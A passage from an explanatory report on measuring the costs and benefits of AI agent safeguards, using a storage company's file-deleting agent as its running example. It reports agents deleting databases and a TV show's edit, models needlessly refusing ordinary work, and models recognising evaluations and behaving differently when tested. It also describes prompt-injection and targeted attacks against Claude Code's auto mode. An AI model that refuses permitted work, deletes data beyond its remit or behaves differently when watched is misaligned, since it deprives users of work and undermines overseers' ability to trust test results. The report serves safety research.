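| Harmful answers to disguised dangerous requests (WildTeaming) | 87.3% | 15.6% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Correct answers to questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | 38.3% | 39.8% |

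Safety training did not visibly reduce performance on ordinary questions, but on dangerous ones there was a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. A version trained to give safe final answers, with no reward for being helpful on dangerous requests, gave harmful answers to only 5.9% of disguised dangerous requests. But its safe answers were less helpful, averaging 1.81 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.60 for the version in the table.

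Trivia questions can't reveal this loss because they are nothing like dangerous requests. Harmless test tasks should therefore include some that look hazardous, such as the storage company's control folders, which hold junk files with names that make them look like contracts.

### Removing knowledge

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

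The loss of 9.5 points is both a drawback and a benefit, because it makes the model less useful to people who test their own company's defences and to criminals. The score measures ability, so it can't show how many attacks the change prevents. An attacker who needs only one success in several tries may hardly notice the difference. The change probably doesn't reduce the performance of an agent that deletes old slide decks, but checking this would require comparing both versions of the model on that kind of work.

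Removing knowledge has one advantage over a separate check for a model like this, whose weights anyone can download. A user can switch off the check on their own computer, but would have to train the model further to add the missing knowledge.

### Checks already in use

Anthropic has published measurements of its constitutional classifiers, which are models that screen a chatbot's conversations, mainly for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. In Anthropic's automated tests, it cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

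Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe a later version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. One classifier, which needs little computing, screens everything and passes only suspicious conversations to a second that needs much more. This arrangement refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and uses about a fortieth of the computing needed to run the second classifier on everything. A safeguard's measured drawbacks can therefore go out of date quickly, and a company that rejected a safeguard because of them should reconsider it when a new version comes out.

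Claude Code's automatic check blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, but a long task has many actions. If false blocks were independent, an agent taking 100 harmless actions would have about a 33% chance of being blocked at least once.

An unattended run ends after three blocks in a row. That would happen less than once in ten million tries if each block were independent, but an agent that needs a blocked action will probably try close variants of it, and the check is likely to block those too. The number of lost tasks could therefore be far higher than the false-block rate suggests, and the only way to find out is to count the runs that end early.

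### Does safety always cost performance?

Many people assume that making an agent safer makes it less useful. Comparisons between models can suggest the opposite. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, ran twelve models through 224 simulated work episodes each, in which a simulated user pressed the agent to overstep its limits. Here are five of the twelve:

| Model | Unsafe runs | Fully or partly completed | Needless refusals |
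|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 52.2% | 25.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.1% | 62.5% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.9% | 42.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.9% | 16.5% | 1.8% |

The safer models generally completed more of their work. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between unsafe runs and completion is −0.853, where −1 would mean that the models' order on one measure was exactly the reverse of their order on the other.

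This doesn't mean that adding a safeguard to a model would make it complete more tasks. The models differ in age, size and training, and a developer that is good at making models capable may also be good at making them safe. The pattern also doesn't always hold. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest adherence of the four models Zhao and colleagues tested before they added any check, but it also had the lowest completion.

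In the airline test, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 without adding guardrails raised completion from 36% to 68% and cut the share of runs known to break a rule from 52% to 20%. Adding guardrails to GPT-4o raised completion only to 48% but eliminated the known violations. A company that made both changes at once and credited the guardrails with the whole improvement would greatly overestimate their effect on completion.

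Among the twelve models, the safer ones tended to refuse needlessly more often, with a rank correlation of about −0.87 between unsafe runs and needless refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused needlessly in about a quarter of its episodes. Llama-3.3-70B did so in fewer than one in fifty, but still completed far fewer tasks.

Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 are on the trade-off curve, because every other model was less safe and completed fewer tasks than at least one of them. Switching from GLM to Sonnet would lose 20 completions in 224 episodes and prevent 34 unsafe runs, or about 0.6 completions lost for each unsafe run prevented. Switching from Llama to either model would improve both safety and task completion.

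People who deny that there is a trade-off and people who insist on one can therefore both cite real results. An agent below the curve can become both safer and more useful, as the car assistant did when it got fixed rules. Once an agent is on the curve, using the available safeguards to reduce harm further also lowers performance.

Safeguards also tend to lose more completions per harmful act prevented as agents improve. Suppose a check loses two completions in every 100 runs and prevents two-thirds of harmful acts. If an agent would commit three harmful acts per 100 runs without the check, the check loses one completion for each harmful act it prevents. If a better model would commit only 0.3 per 100 runs and the check still blocks as much legitimate work, it loses ten completions for each harmful act it prevents.

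## Calculating an exchange rate for a deployed agent

Whether preventing one harmful act is worth losing ten completed tasks depends on the value of each. If the storage company can estimate in dollars what a harmful act costs and what a completed task is worth, it can divide the first by the second to get its exchange rate, the number of completions worth losing to prevent one harmful act. It can then compare that rate with the number of completions a check actually loses for each harmful act it prevents.

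### One month of clean-up

The figures in this example are invented. The company has extended its agent to all its offices, and the agent now has 100,000 folders to clear each month. About 2% of the folders contain a hazard, meaning a file that looks like junk but that somebody needs. A new check lowers the agent's completion rate from 80% to 76%. It also lowers the share of hazardous folders in which the agent deletes the needed file, from 10% to 4%.

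| Per month | Without the check | With the check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | 80,000 | 76,000 | 4,000 lost |
| Folders with a hazard | 2,000 | 2,000 | None |
| Harmful acts | 200 | 80 | 120 prevented |

The measured cost is 4,000 ÷ 120, or about 33 completions per harmful act prevented.

Suppose each lost task costs $5, because an employee has to spend ten minutes on the folder, and each wrongly deleted file costs $400 to recreate. The exchange rate is then 400 ÷ 5, or 80 completions per harmful act, well above the roughly 33 completions lost for each harmful act the check prevents. The company gives up $20,000 of work a month to avoid $48,000 of harm, so it should adopt the check.

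If recreating a file costs only $100, the exchange rate is 20 and the benefit is $12,000. The check now costs 1.67 times its benefit, so whether the company can refuse it depends on the disproportion factor, the British allowance for spending more on safety than the harm is worth. The company can refuse the check if the factor is 1, but not if it is 2. A factor above 1 is easier to defend if the files belong to customers than if they are the company's own slide decks.

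If one harmful act in 1,000 costs $1 million, perhaps because the file was evidence in a lawsuit, the check prevents 0.12 of these losses a month, or about one every eight months. That adds $120,000 to the monthly benefit, ten times the benefit of preventing all the $100 mistakes, and lowers the ratio from 1.67 to 0.15.

The decision therefore depends on how often a harmful act causes a large loss, which is the number the company knows least about. If an ordinary mistake costs $100, the check breaks even when one harmful act in 15,000 costs $1 million. Without the check, the agent would commit about 2,400 harmful acts a year. At the break-even rate, the company would have about an 85% chance of seeing no $1 million loss in a year, so a first year without one would be very weak evidence that the true rate is lower.

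If the million-dollar files are signed contracts, the company's fixed limit of one lost contract in ten years also applies. Even with the check, the agent would lose about one a year. The check would be well worth using but wouldn't meet the limit, so the company would also need something like the recoverable trash folder.

### What incidents have cost

Few published figures could replace the invented prices. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study for the security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) reviewed 7,246 public incident records and found 188 cases in which an agent harmed an organisation without an attacker being involved. These include 65 cases of deleted data or code, but only 19 of financial harm. The table lists some of the losses they describe and one from Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

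| Incident | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Agents stuck in endless loops (three cases) | $47,000 each |
| Coding agent that kept retrying | $4,200 in three hours |
| Trading agent | 62% of its capital in 17 days |
| Agent that deleted and recreated part of an Amazon cloud system | Outage of about 13 hours |
| Deletion of PocketOS's database | More than two days of recovery work |
| Deletion of a finished season of a TV show | Months of work |

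Most of the dollar figures are computing bills, which are easy to read off an invoice. Three of the bills are for exactly $47,000, so some may be retellings of the same story. Reports of deletions, the storage company's main worry, usually describe the damage without giving a dollar amount.

How much harm a deletion does also depends on whether anyone can undo it. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS recovered partly from a three-month-old backup and permanently lost some recent data, although the cloud provider later restored the deleted data. ITPro reports that until the incident, a deletion command sent by a program took effect immediately and nobody could reverse it. The same nine-second mistake could therefore cause a few days of disruption or a permanent loss, depending on what the provider could restore.

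Two surveys report on losses from AI incidents, but neither result includes the number of harmful acts behind the losses, so neither can be used to calculate an average cost per act. According to IT Brief New Zealand, 21% of the 300 senior executives in one survey said their most significant AI-related security incident had cost $1 million or more. In the other, a survey of 418 IT and security professionals described by The Paypers, 43% of organisations that had incidents with agents reported disruption and 35% reported financial losses.

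Public incidents probably exaggerate that average. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records, 92 of them failures that no attacker triggered. Real harm occurred in 87 of those 92. The share is most likely that high because few people report a deleted file that someone restored within a minute. Kumar and colleagues left out financial losses because too few records included them. They also warn that the registry can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, since nobody knows how many agents were running.

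Insurers can't fill the gap yet. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that there are no histories of settled insurance claims for AI agents. They based the dollar scale of their own model on 31 public cases.

The company is better off estimating the value of its own files from the hours people would need to recreate them and what it would owe others if the files couldn't be recreated. It doesn't need an exact figure. The check costs $20,000 in lost work and prevents 120 harmful acts, so at a factor of 1 it is worth having if the average harmful act, including the rare disasters, costs more than about $167.

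### From test rates to real work

Benchmarks can't supply the number of harmful acts directly either. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), eleven models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs on office tasks. At that rate the storage agent would commit 15,200 harmful acts a month instead of 200. But the testers had built traps into their tasks, and most real folders contain none.

Some tests deliberately exaggerate ordinary risk even more. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes altering harmless instructions to find versions that lead agents to do harm. The researchers kept a task only if its original version caused no harm in five trials. This is a good way to discover how an agent can fail, but the resulting harm rate applies only to the altered instructions.

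To convert a test result, the company needs to know how common the hazard is in its own work:

harmful acts = tasks × share with the hazard × harm rate when the hazard is present

If there are several kinds of hazard, the calculation should treat each one separately and add the results. As *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out, a 1% failure rate matters far more in a common situation than in a rare one.

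The share of tasks that contain the hazard can reverse the decision about whether to use the check. Throughout the table, the check loses 4,000 completions, worth $20,000. The last column values each harmful act at an average of $1,100, which is the $100 price plus a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million loss.

| Folders with a hazard | Harmful acts prevented | Completions lost for each | Benefit at $100 | Benefit at $400 | Benefit at $1,100 |
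|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12 | 333 | $1,200 | $4,800 | $13,200 |
| 1% | 60 | 67 | $6,000 | $24,000 | $66,000 |
| 2% | 120 | 33 | $12,000 | $48,000 | $132,000 |
| 5% | 300 | 13 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $330,000 |
| 100%, as in many tests | 6,000 | 0.67 | $600,000 | $2.4 million | $6.6 million |

If each harmful act costs $100, the check breaks even when 3.3% of folders contain a hazard. The break-even rate falls to 0.83% at $400 and 0.3% at $1,100. Someone who used the test rates without adjusting them would overestimate the benefit by a factor of fifty and adopt almost any check.

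Employees could estimate the share of hazardous folders by inspecting a random sample. If hazards are more common in the test than in real folders, the company can correct for this by weighting the test runs. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this while training agents. On two of its benchmarks, 40% of training runs contain a hazard but the target rate is 10%, so each hazardous run counts as 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 of a run and each safe one as 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 runs. For a real rate of 2%, the weights would be 0.05 and about 1.63. The same weights correct the completion rate, which matters if the check blocks more work in hazardous folders than in ordinary ones.

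The harm rate when a hazard is present can also differ between testing and real use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a harmful request can change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The company should therefore test the agent with the range of instructions its employees write.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure before they estimate how many failures an agent will produce in use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates this estimate by multiplying the number of requests by the failure rate. In its tests, the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, while another model, Gemma, produced almost none. Over 100,000 similar requests, counting gibberish as a failure would add 6,100 failures for GPT-OSS and hardly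 any for Gemma.

Finally, the 2% is an average. Suppose a tenth of the folders contain 80% of the hazards. If the company uses the check only in those folders, it loses 400 completions, worth $2,000, and prevents 96 harmful acts, worth $9,600 at $100 each. In the other folders, the check would lose $18,000 of work to prevent $2,400 of harm.

### Maximising performance under a hazard limit

So far the company has started from a price and asked whether a check is worth it. It could instead start from a limit on harmful acts and look for the best performance within it:

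maximise P(s) subject to H(s) ≤ h

Here s is a setting of the check, P(s) is the number of completions a month at that setting, H(s) is the number of harmful acts, and h is the limit. Suppose the check has three settings besides off, and the example uses the standard one.

| Setting | Completions | Harmful acts | Completions lost per further act prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 80,000 | 200 | |
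| Light | 79,400 | 140 | 10 |
| Standard | 76,000 | 80 | 57 |
| Strict | 70,000 | 50 | 200 |

(The last column compares each setting with the next weaker one, so the standard setting's figure is 57 and not its average of 33.)

Suppose the limit is 100 harmful acts a month. No single setting causes exactly 100, but the company can use the light setting on a random third of the folders and the standard setting on the rest. The agent then causes 100 harmful acts on average and completes about 77,133 tasks.

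Mathematicians solve such problems by combining the goal and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = P(s) − λ × (H(s) − h)

The multiplier λ is the number of completions subtracted from a setting's score for each harmful act above the limit, or added for each one below it. In this example the right λ is about 57. The light setting then scores 79,400 − 57 × 40 and the standard one scores 76,000 + 57 × 20. Both scores are about 77,130, and the other two settings score less.

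This also explains why λ is the performance gained by loosening the limit slightly. At this λ no setting scores above 77,133, so a setting or mixture that causes 101 harmful acts can complete at most 77,133 + λ tasks. The company can reach that maximum by moving one folder in 60 from the standard setting to the light one. Economists call λ a shadow price. (In the collision-warning software, λ was the price of an alert measured in conflicts, so the exchange rate there was 1/λ. Here λ is the exchange rate itself.)

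At $5 a task, 57 completions are worth about $283. By choosing a limit of 100, the company acts as if a harmful act cost $283, even if nobody named a price. Managers should tighten the limit if they believe the true figure is higher, such as $1,100, and loosen it if they believe the figure is lower, such as $100.

A limit on lost performance works the same way. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that a limit on unnecessary refusals is equivalent to a fixed penalty for each one. As with the mixture of settings, a model may have to choose at random in borderline cases to reach the limit exactly.

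Software can find λ by trial and error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes raising λ during training whenever the agent exceeds its safety budget, which increases the penalty for unsafe actions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) estimates λ from a small set of examples, for use while a model writes its answers. Suppose the storage company starts with λ = 20 and, after each trial month, changes it by half the difference between the number of harmful acts and the limit. At 20 the company chooses the light setting and causes 40 acts too many, so λ rises to 40. The same happens at 40, so λ rises to 60. At 60 the standard setting is better and causes 20 fewer acts than allowed, so λ falls to 50. From then on λ cycles through 70, 60 and 50. The company uses the light setting one month in three, which is the same mixture as before.

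### When the hazard doubles

While conditions stay the same, a limit on harmful acts and an exchange rate can lead to the same choice. A company that allows 80 harmful acts a month and one that counts each harmful act as offsetting 80 completions would both choose the standard setting. If an office then moves its archive into the shared folders and the share of tasks with a hazard rises from 2% to 4%, every setting will cause twice as many harmful acts.

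The company with the exchange rate keeps the standard setting, because the strict one would lose 100 completions for each additional harmful act it prevented. Its agent still completes 76,000 tasks but now causes 160 harmful acts. The company with the limit can't meet it at any setting if the agent works in every folder. Its best option is to use the strict setting on 80% of the folders and keep the agent out of the rest, which brings harmful acts back to 80 and cuts completions to 56,000.

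The limit on harmful acts has prevented 80 of them but lost 20,000 task completions, or 250 for each act prevented. That trade may be worthwhile to protect customers' records, but hardly to protect slide decks. A fixed exchange rate keeps the loss of work steady and lets harm grow, while a limit does the opposite.

A company that prefers a limit should still recalculate λ from time to time. In this case λ has jumped to 700 completions, or $3,500, per harmful act.

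### Average months and worst months

A guaranteed loss of $10,000 and a 1% chance of losing $1 million have the same average loss, but only the second could bankrupt a small firm. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in only the worst cases. At the 95% level, these are the worst 5%.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the difference with American investments from 1927 to 2025. Shares returned an average of 12.2% a year but lost an average of 14.4% in their worst 25% of years. One-month Treasury bills returned an average of 3.3% a year and gained an average of 0.2% in their worst 25% of years. An investor who looks only at the worst years buys the bills and gives up almost nine percentage points of average annual return, which would be a serious mistake for most people saving over forty years.

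For the storage company, we use the case where mistakes cost $100 and there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 million loss, and we treat the large losses as independent. The last row adds a backup that recovers nine in ten of the million-dollar files.

| Safeguard | Average monthly loss | Average loss in the worst 5% of months |
|---|---|---|
| None | $220,000 | About $1.39 million |
| The check | $88,000 | About $1.07 million |
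| The check and the backup | $16,000 | About $170,000 |

The check cuts the average loss by 60% but the CVaR by only 23%. Even with the check, a million-dollar loss happens in about 8% of months, so all of the worst 5% of months still include one. With the backup, such a loss happens in fewer than one month in a hundred. The check might be enough for a company that could survive any single month's losses, but a company that couldn't should get the backup first.

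Xu and colleagues use both measures to price insurance for agents. Their premium covers the expected loss plus a charge proportional to the CVaR. In their simulations, more accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses, since insurance only moves a loss to someone else. Intervening in risky runs did reduce them. On 1,000 recorded runs by coding agents, intervening only when the expected saving exceeded the cost lowered the CVaR by 72%. This matched the protection from a panel of AI reviewers while reviewing 18.8% of runs instead of 51.3%. The runs were real, but the researchers assigned the dollar losses by rule, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

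### Training an agent on its worst attempts

Developers can also build this caution into the agent. In a common training method called GRPO, a model attempts the same task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Dong and colleagues argue that this teaches agents to gamble. Checking before acting lowers the score a little every time, while acting directly goes wrong only occasionally, so acting directly has the better average score.

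An alternative, tail-aware post-training (TAP), gives bad attempts far more influence. It weights each attempt by e^(−2z), where z is how many standard deviations its score is above the group's average. An attempt two standard deviations below average counts about 55 times as much as an average one. TAP resembles conditional value at risk (CVaR) but has no cutoff between the tail and the rest.

One of their examples shows what this does to the exchange rate. Acting directly causes harm one time in ten, at a loss of 1.5 points, and checking first costs 0.3 points. The expected loss is only 0.15, so a method based on averages skips the check. The risk-averse user in their model would pay up to:

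½ × ln(0.9 + 0.1 × e^(2 × 1.5)) ≈ 0.53

That is about 3.6 times the expected loss, so risk aversion works like a disproportion factor of 3.6. Unlike a fixed factor, it grows as the harm becomes rarer. By the same formula, it would be about 5.8 if the harm happened one time in a hundred.

To test TAP, Dong and colleagues built SafeTask, a set of 1,295 harmless requests in which a hidden hazard appears in about 12% of runs. In one task, a user asks the agent to retire old database tables, which may hold prices stored nowhere else. The results table gives the share of hazardous runs that ended in harm, followed by the share of safe runs the agent completed.

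| Training | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 91.6% / 96.7% | 84.8% / 88.2% | 78.9% / 95.9% |
| GRPO | 99.7% / 99.7% | 99.3% / 98.9% | 99.0% / 99.5% |
| GRPO with a limit on harm | 99.1% / 99.4% | 97.2% / 97.8% | 96.8% / 95.8% |
| TAP | 66.5% / 99.0% | 81.6% / 94.1% | 56.9% / 94.8% |

GRPO made all three models more dangerous, and adding a limit with a growing multiplier barely helped. TAP made them safer than before training, though they still did harm in more than half of the hazardous runs. At SafeTask's hazard rate, Gemma completes about 0.8 fewer tasks with TAP than with GRPO for each harmful act prevented. If only 2% of tasks contained a hazard, it would complete about 5.5 fewer for each one.

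The researchers chose tasks on which the two methods would disagree, keeping a task only if acting directly earned more on average than the best safe approach. The penalties were also small. A catastrophe typically lost the agent 0.7 points, while a completed task earned up to 1. An agent trained to maximize its average score was therefore right to risk a catastrophe under this scoring.

Even with a penalty eight times as large, the agent still caused harm in 94% to 96% of hazardous runs. GRPO rescales the scores within each group of attempts, which largely cancels the effect of the penalty's size. A developer who sets the training penalty for a harmful act equal to the reward for 100 completions may get an agent that behaves as if the penalty were far smaller, so the developer has to measure the agent's actual exchange rate.

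The −2 in TAP's weights sets how cautious the agent becomes. Dong and colleagues used this value for every model and benchmark without tuning, and describe it as the user's aversion to risk. Users differ in how averse they are to risk, and a choice experiment like the one on weight-loss devices could measure by how much.

### A risk budget for a whole run

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also limits the worst outcomes, but without changing the model. Its system gives each run a risk budget that all steps share. Before each step, the system samples several possible results of the proposed action, scores how dangerous each one is, and averages the worst scores, with the most weight on the very worst. (With equal weights, this would be CVaR.) If this average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action and the agent tries another. After several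 rejections, typically three, the run ends with a safe default answer.

Suppose the budget is 20 and earlier steps have used 12. A deletion whose worst results average 10 would have passed at the start of the run, but now the system rejects it. A check that evaluates each step separately would give the same result both times.

Pan and colleagues tested the system mainly against attackers. Averaged over four models, attacks through the user's instructions succeeded 45% of the time, down from 77% without a defence. The success rate of attacks hidden in material the agent reads fell from 49% to 30%. Performance on tasks without an attack rose from 61.8% to 63.6%, so in these tests the system reduced successful attacks without lowering performance.

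When the researchers replaced the average of the worst results with an ordinary average, direct attacks succeeded 79% of the time, about as often as with no defence. Part of the increase may be because an ordinary average is lower than an average of the worst cases, so the same budget lets more actions through. A fair comparison would tighten the budget until both versions blocked the same share of harmless actions. But a looser budget wouldn't explain why performance without attacks also fell, to 59%.

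Pan and colleagues chose the budget and the cutoff by varying each while holding the other fixed. With a larger budget, the agent finished more work, but more attacks succeeded. They settled on a budget of about 20 and a cutoff of about 0.95 (the worst 5% of sampled results) as a "practical sweet point". The budget is in units of their own danger score, so 20 has no meaning outside their system. With 20 samples per step, their formula would use only the worst two, so one unlucky sample could decide whether an action goes ahead.

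Calling a point on the curve a sweet spot also assumes an unstated exchange rate. The storage company could instead choose its budget from its own prices. It would run the agent at several budgets, count completions and harmful acts at each, adjust the counts to match its real share of hazardous folders, and keep tightening the budget until preventing one more harmful act would lose more than 80 completions.

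## Checking that the tests can support the limit

The calculations so far have treated the hazard rate as known, but the storage company has to estimate it from a limited number of test runs. An agent with a fairly high hazard rate can easily complete a small number of runs without doing anything harmful. Before relying on a limit, the company should work out whether its tests include enough runs to show that the agent meets the limit.

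### The rule of three

Suppose an agent commits a harmful act in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another. The chance that a single run is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean test becomes. Statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

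(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If n independent runs contain no harmful act, the 95% upper bound on the hazard rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The same rule gives the Maestro implant's figure of about 1.3% (3/233), since none of its 233 patients died.

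| Limit | Clean runs needed | Time at one run a night |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 8 years |
| One lost contract in 3,650 runs | 10,950 | 30 years |
| One loss of customers' records in 36,500 runs | 109,500 | 300 years |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 8 million years |

The company can save time by running many copies of the agent at once on copies of its folders. This makes the first two limits easy enough to test, as long as the folders differ enough for the runs to be independent.

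The 95% confidence level applies only if the company runs the test once. An agent with a hazard rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a hazard. If the company keeps rewording the instructions and repeating the test, and the rewording doesn't change the hazard rate, the agent has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

A short test also fails many good agents. An agent with a hazard rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 clean runs. The company can make the test fairer by allowing a few harmful acts and adding runs to compensate:

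| Harmful acts in the test | 95% upper bound | Runs needed to support a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 474 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 630 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 1,051 |

With 1,051 runs and up to five harmful acts allowed, the same agent passes 57% of the time. The company has to choose the row before the test starts, because otherwise it could keep adding runs until the result looked good.

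The company should compare the limit with the upper bound rather than the observed rate, because the upper bound gives a wider safety margin when there is less evidence. An observed rate of 1% has an upper bound of 4.7% if it comes from one harmful act in 100 runs, but only 1.2% if it comes from 100 in 10,000. Claude Code's two-stage check missed about nine of 52 dangerous actions, which is a miss rate of 17% with an upper bound of about 28%.

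### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

Engineers would need about 3 billion flight hours of testing without a failure to support the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures. A thousand test rigs running day and night would take about 340 years to complete those hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods can't establish the reliability of software that lives depend on.

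They also examined two possible shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but these models also require too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the system fails only if several versions fail together.

Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But the pair exceeds the limit if the second version also fails in more than one in 10,000 of the hours when the first one does. To rule this out by the rule of three, engineers would have to observe 30,000 failures of the first version, with the second working every time. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that takes 3 billion hours, so the shortcut saves no testing time. Butler and Finelli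 therefore argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at such low rates.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

Aviation therefore deals separately with worn-out parts and faulty designs. Engineers can measure how often a pump or a circuit fails and calculate how often several will fail together, because parts mostly wear out independently. But a programming error is present in every copy of a program from the first day. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). The standard instead prescribes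 how developers must specify, write, review and test the software, with stricter requirements for more dangerous functions.

Some designs are easier to check than others. Johnson and Butler explain in *Design for Validation* that mathematical proof is practical only if engineers design the system to allow it, and that reliability calculations are practical only if few components interact.

Nobody can check a language model this way, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, not written requirements. But the company can design the system so that the strictest limits don't depend on the model alone. Suppose the agent can only move files to the trash folder, and employees restore 99 of every 100 contracts trashed by mistake. The agent can then trash a contract by mistake once every 36.5 nights, and the company will still lose only one every ten years on average. About 110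 nights without a trashed contract would support that rate, compared with 30 years without a deleted contract for an agent that deletes files permanently.

The company also needs evidence that employees restore 99 in 100 trashed contracts. This takes about 300 drills in which someone puts a contract in the trash, and an employee has to notice every time. The drills should use contracts that nobody has opened for years, since the agent is most likely to mistake those for junk and employees are least likely to notice they are gone. If employees do badly, the company could have a program compare the trash with its register of contracts each night.

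### 720 attempts, 72 scenarios

Running the same test again adds less evidence than running a new one. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code's auto mode. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each. It had kept the scenarios from Anthropic, and each one hid an attacker's instructions in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

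If all 720 attempts are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/720, or about 0.4%. But an attack that fails once will probably fail again in the same scenario. If all ten attempts in each scenario had the same result, the test would amount to only 72 trials, and the upper bound would be about 4%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use this formula for the number of independent trials that a repeated test is worth:

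effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With r = 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 2.3%. Since no attack succeeded, r can't be estimated from the results, so a cautious reader should use 4%. Adding scenarios would lower that figure, but repeating the same ones wouldn't.

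Both bounds cover only attacks like the 72 in the test. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a researcher's later, targeted attack on auto mode succeeded in most of a small number of tries. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because Trajectory Labs measured how often a particular set of attacks works, while a determined attacker looks for one outside that set.

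A security test should include adaptive attackers, who can study the defence and change their approach after each failure. The success rate per attacker also matters. If each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Comparing two safeguards

A small number of runs can also make one safeguard look better than another by chance. In the OSGuard test, for example, unsafe completions fell only from 17 of 45 runs without the check to 15 of 45 with it. If the two sets of runs had used different tasks, the check's true effect on the unsafe completion rate could be anything from a rise of about 15 percentage points to a fall of about 24.

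Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan used the same tasks with and without the check, so McNemar's test applies. Only two tasks changed in safety, and both became safer. If the check had no effect, two changes would both be improvements a quarter of the time. At least six tasks would have to change, all for the better or all for the worse, before chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 5% of the time.

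Pairing runs like this can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a check cuts the hazard rate from 10% to 5%, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If it uses different folders with and without the check, it needs about 430 folders for each condition. If it uses the same folders both times, and the agent behaves identically except when the check stops it, about 160 are enough. Agents are rarely that consistent, and if random variation makes an additional 2% of folders go wrong only with the check and another 2% only without it, the company needs about 280.

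The company can remove much of this variation by starting both runs from the same point. The check has no effect on a run until it first stops an action, so testers can record a single run up to that point and then continue it twice, once with the action stopped and once with it allowed.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is useful only if the agent behaves the same way in the test as it does at work, and recent models often recognise tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini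 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests were long tasks in which the agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models behaved less safely in the tests than in real use, so these tests exaggerated the hazard.

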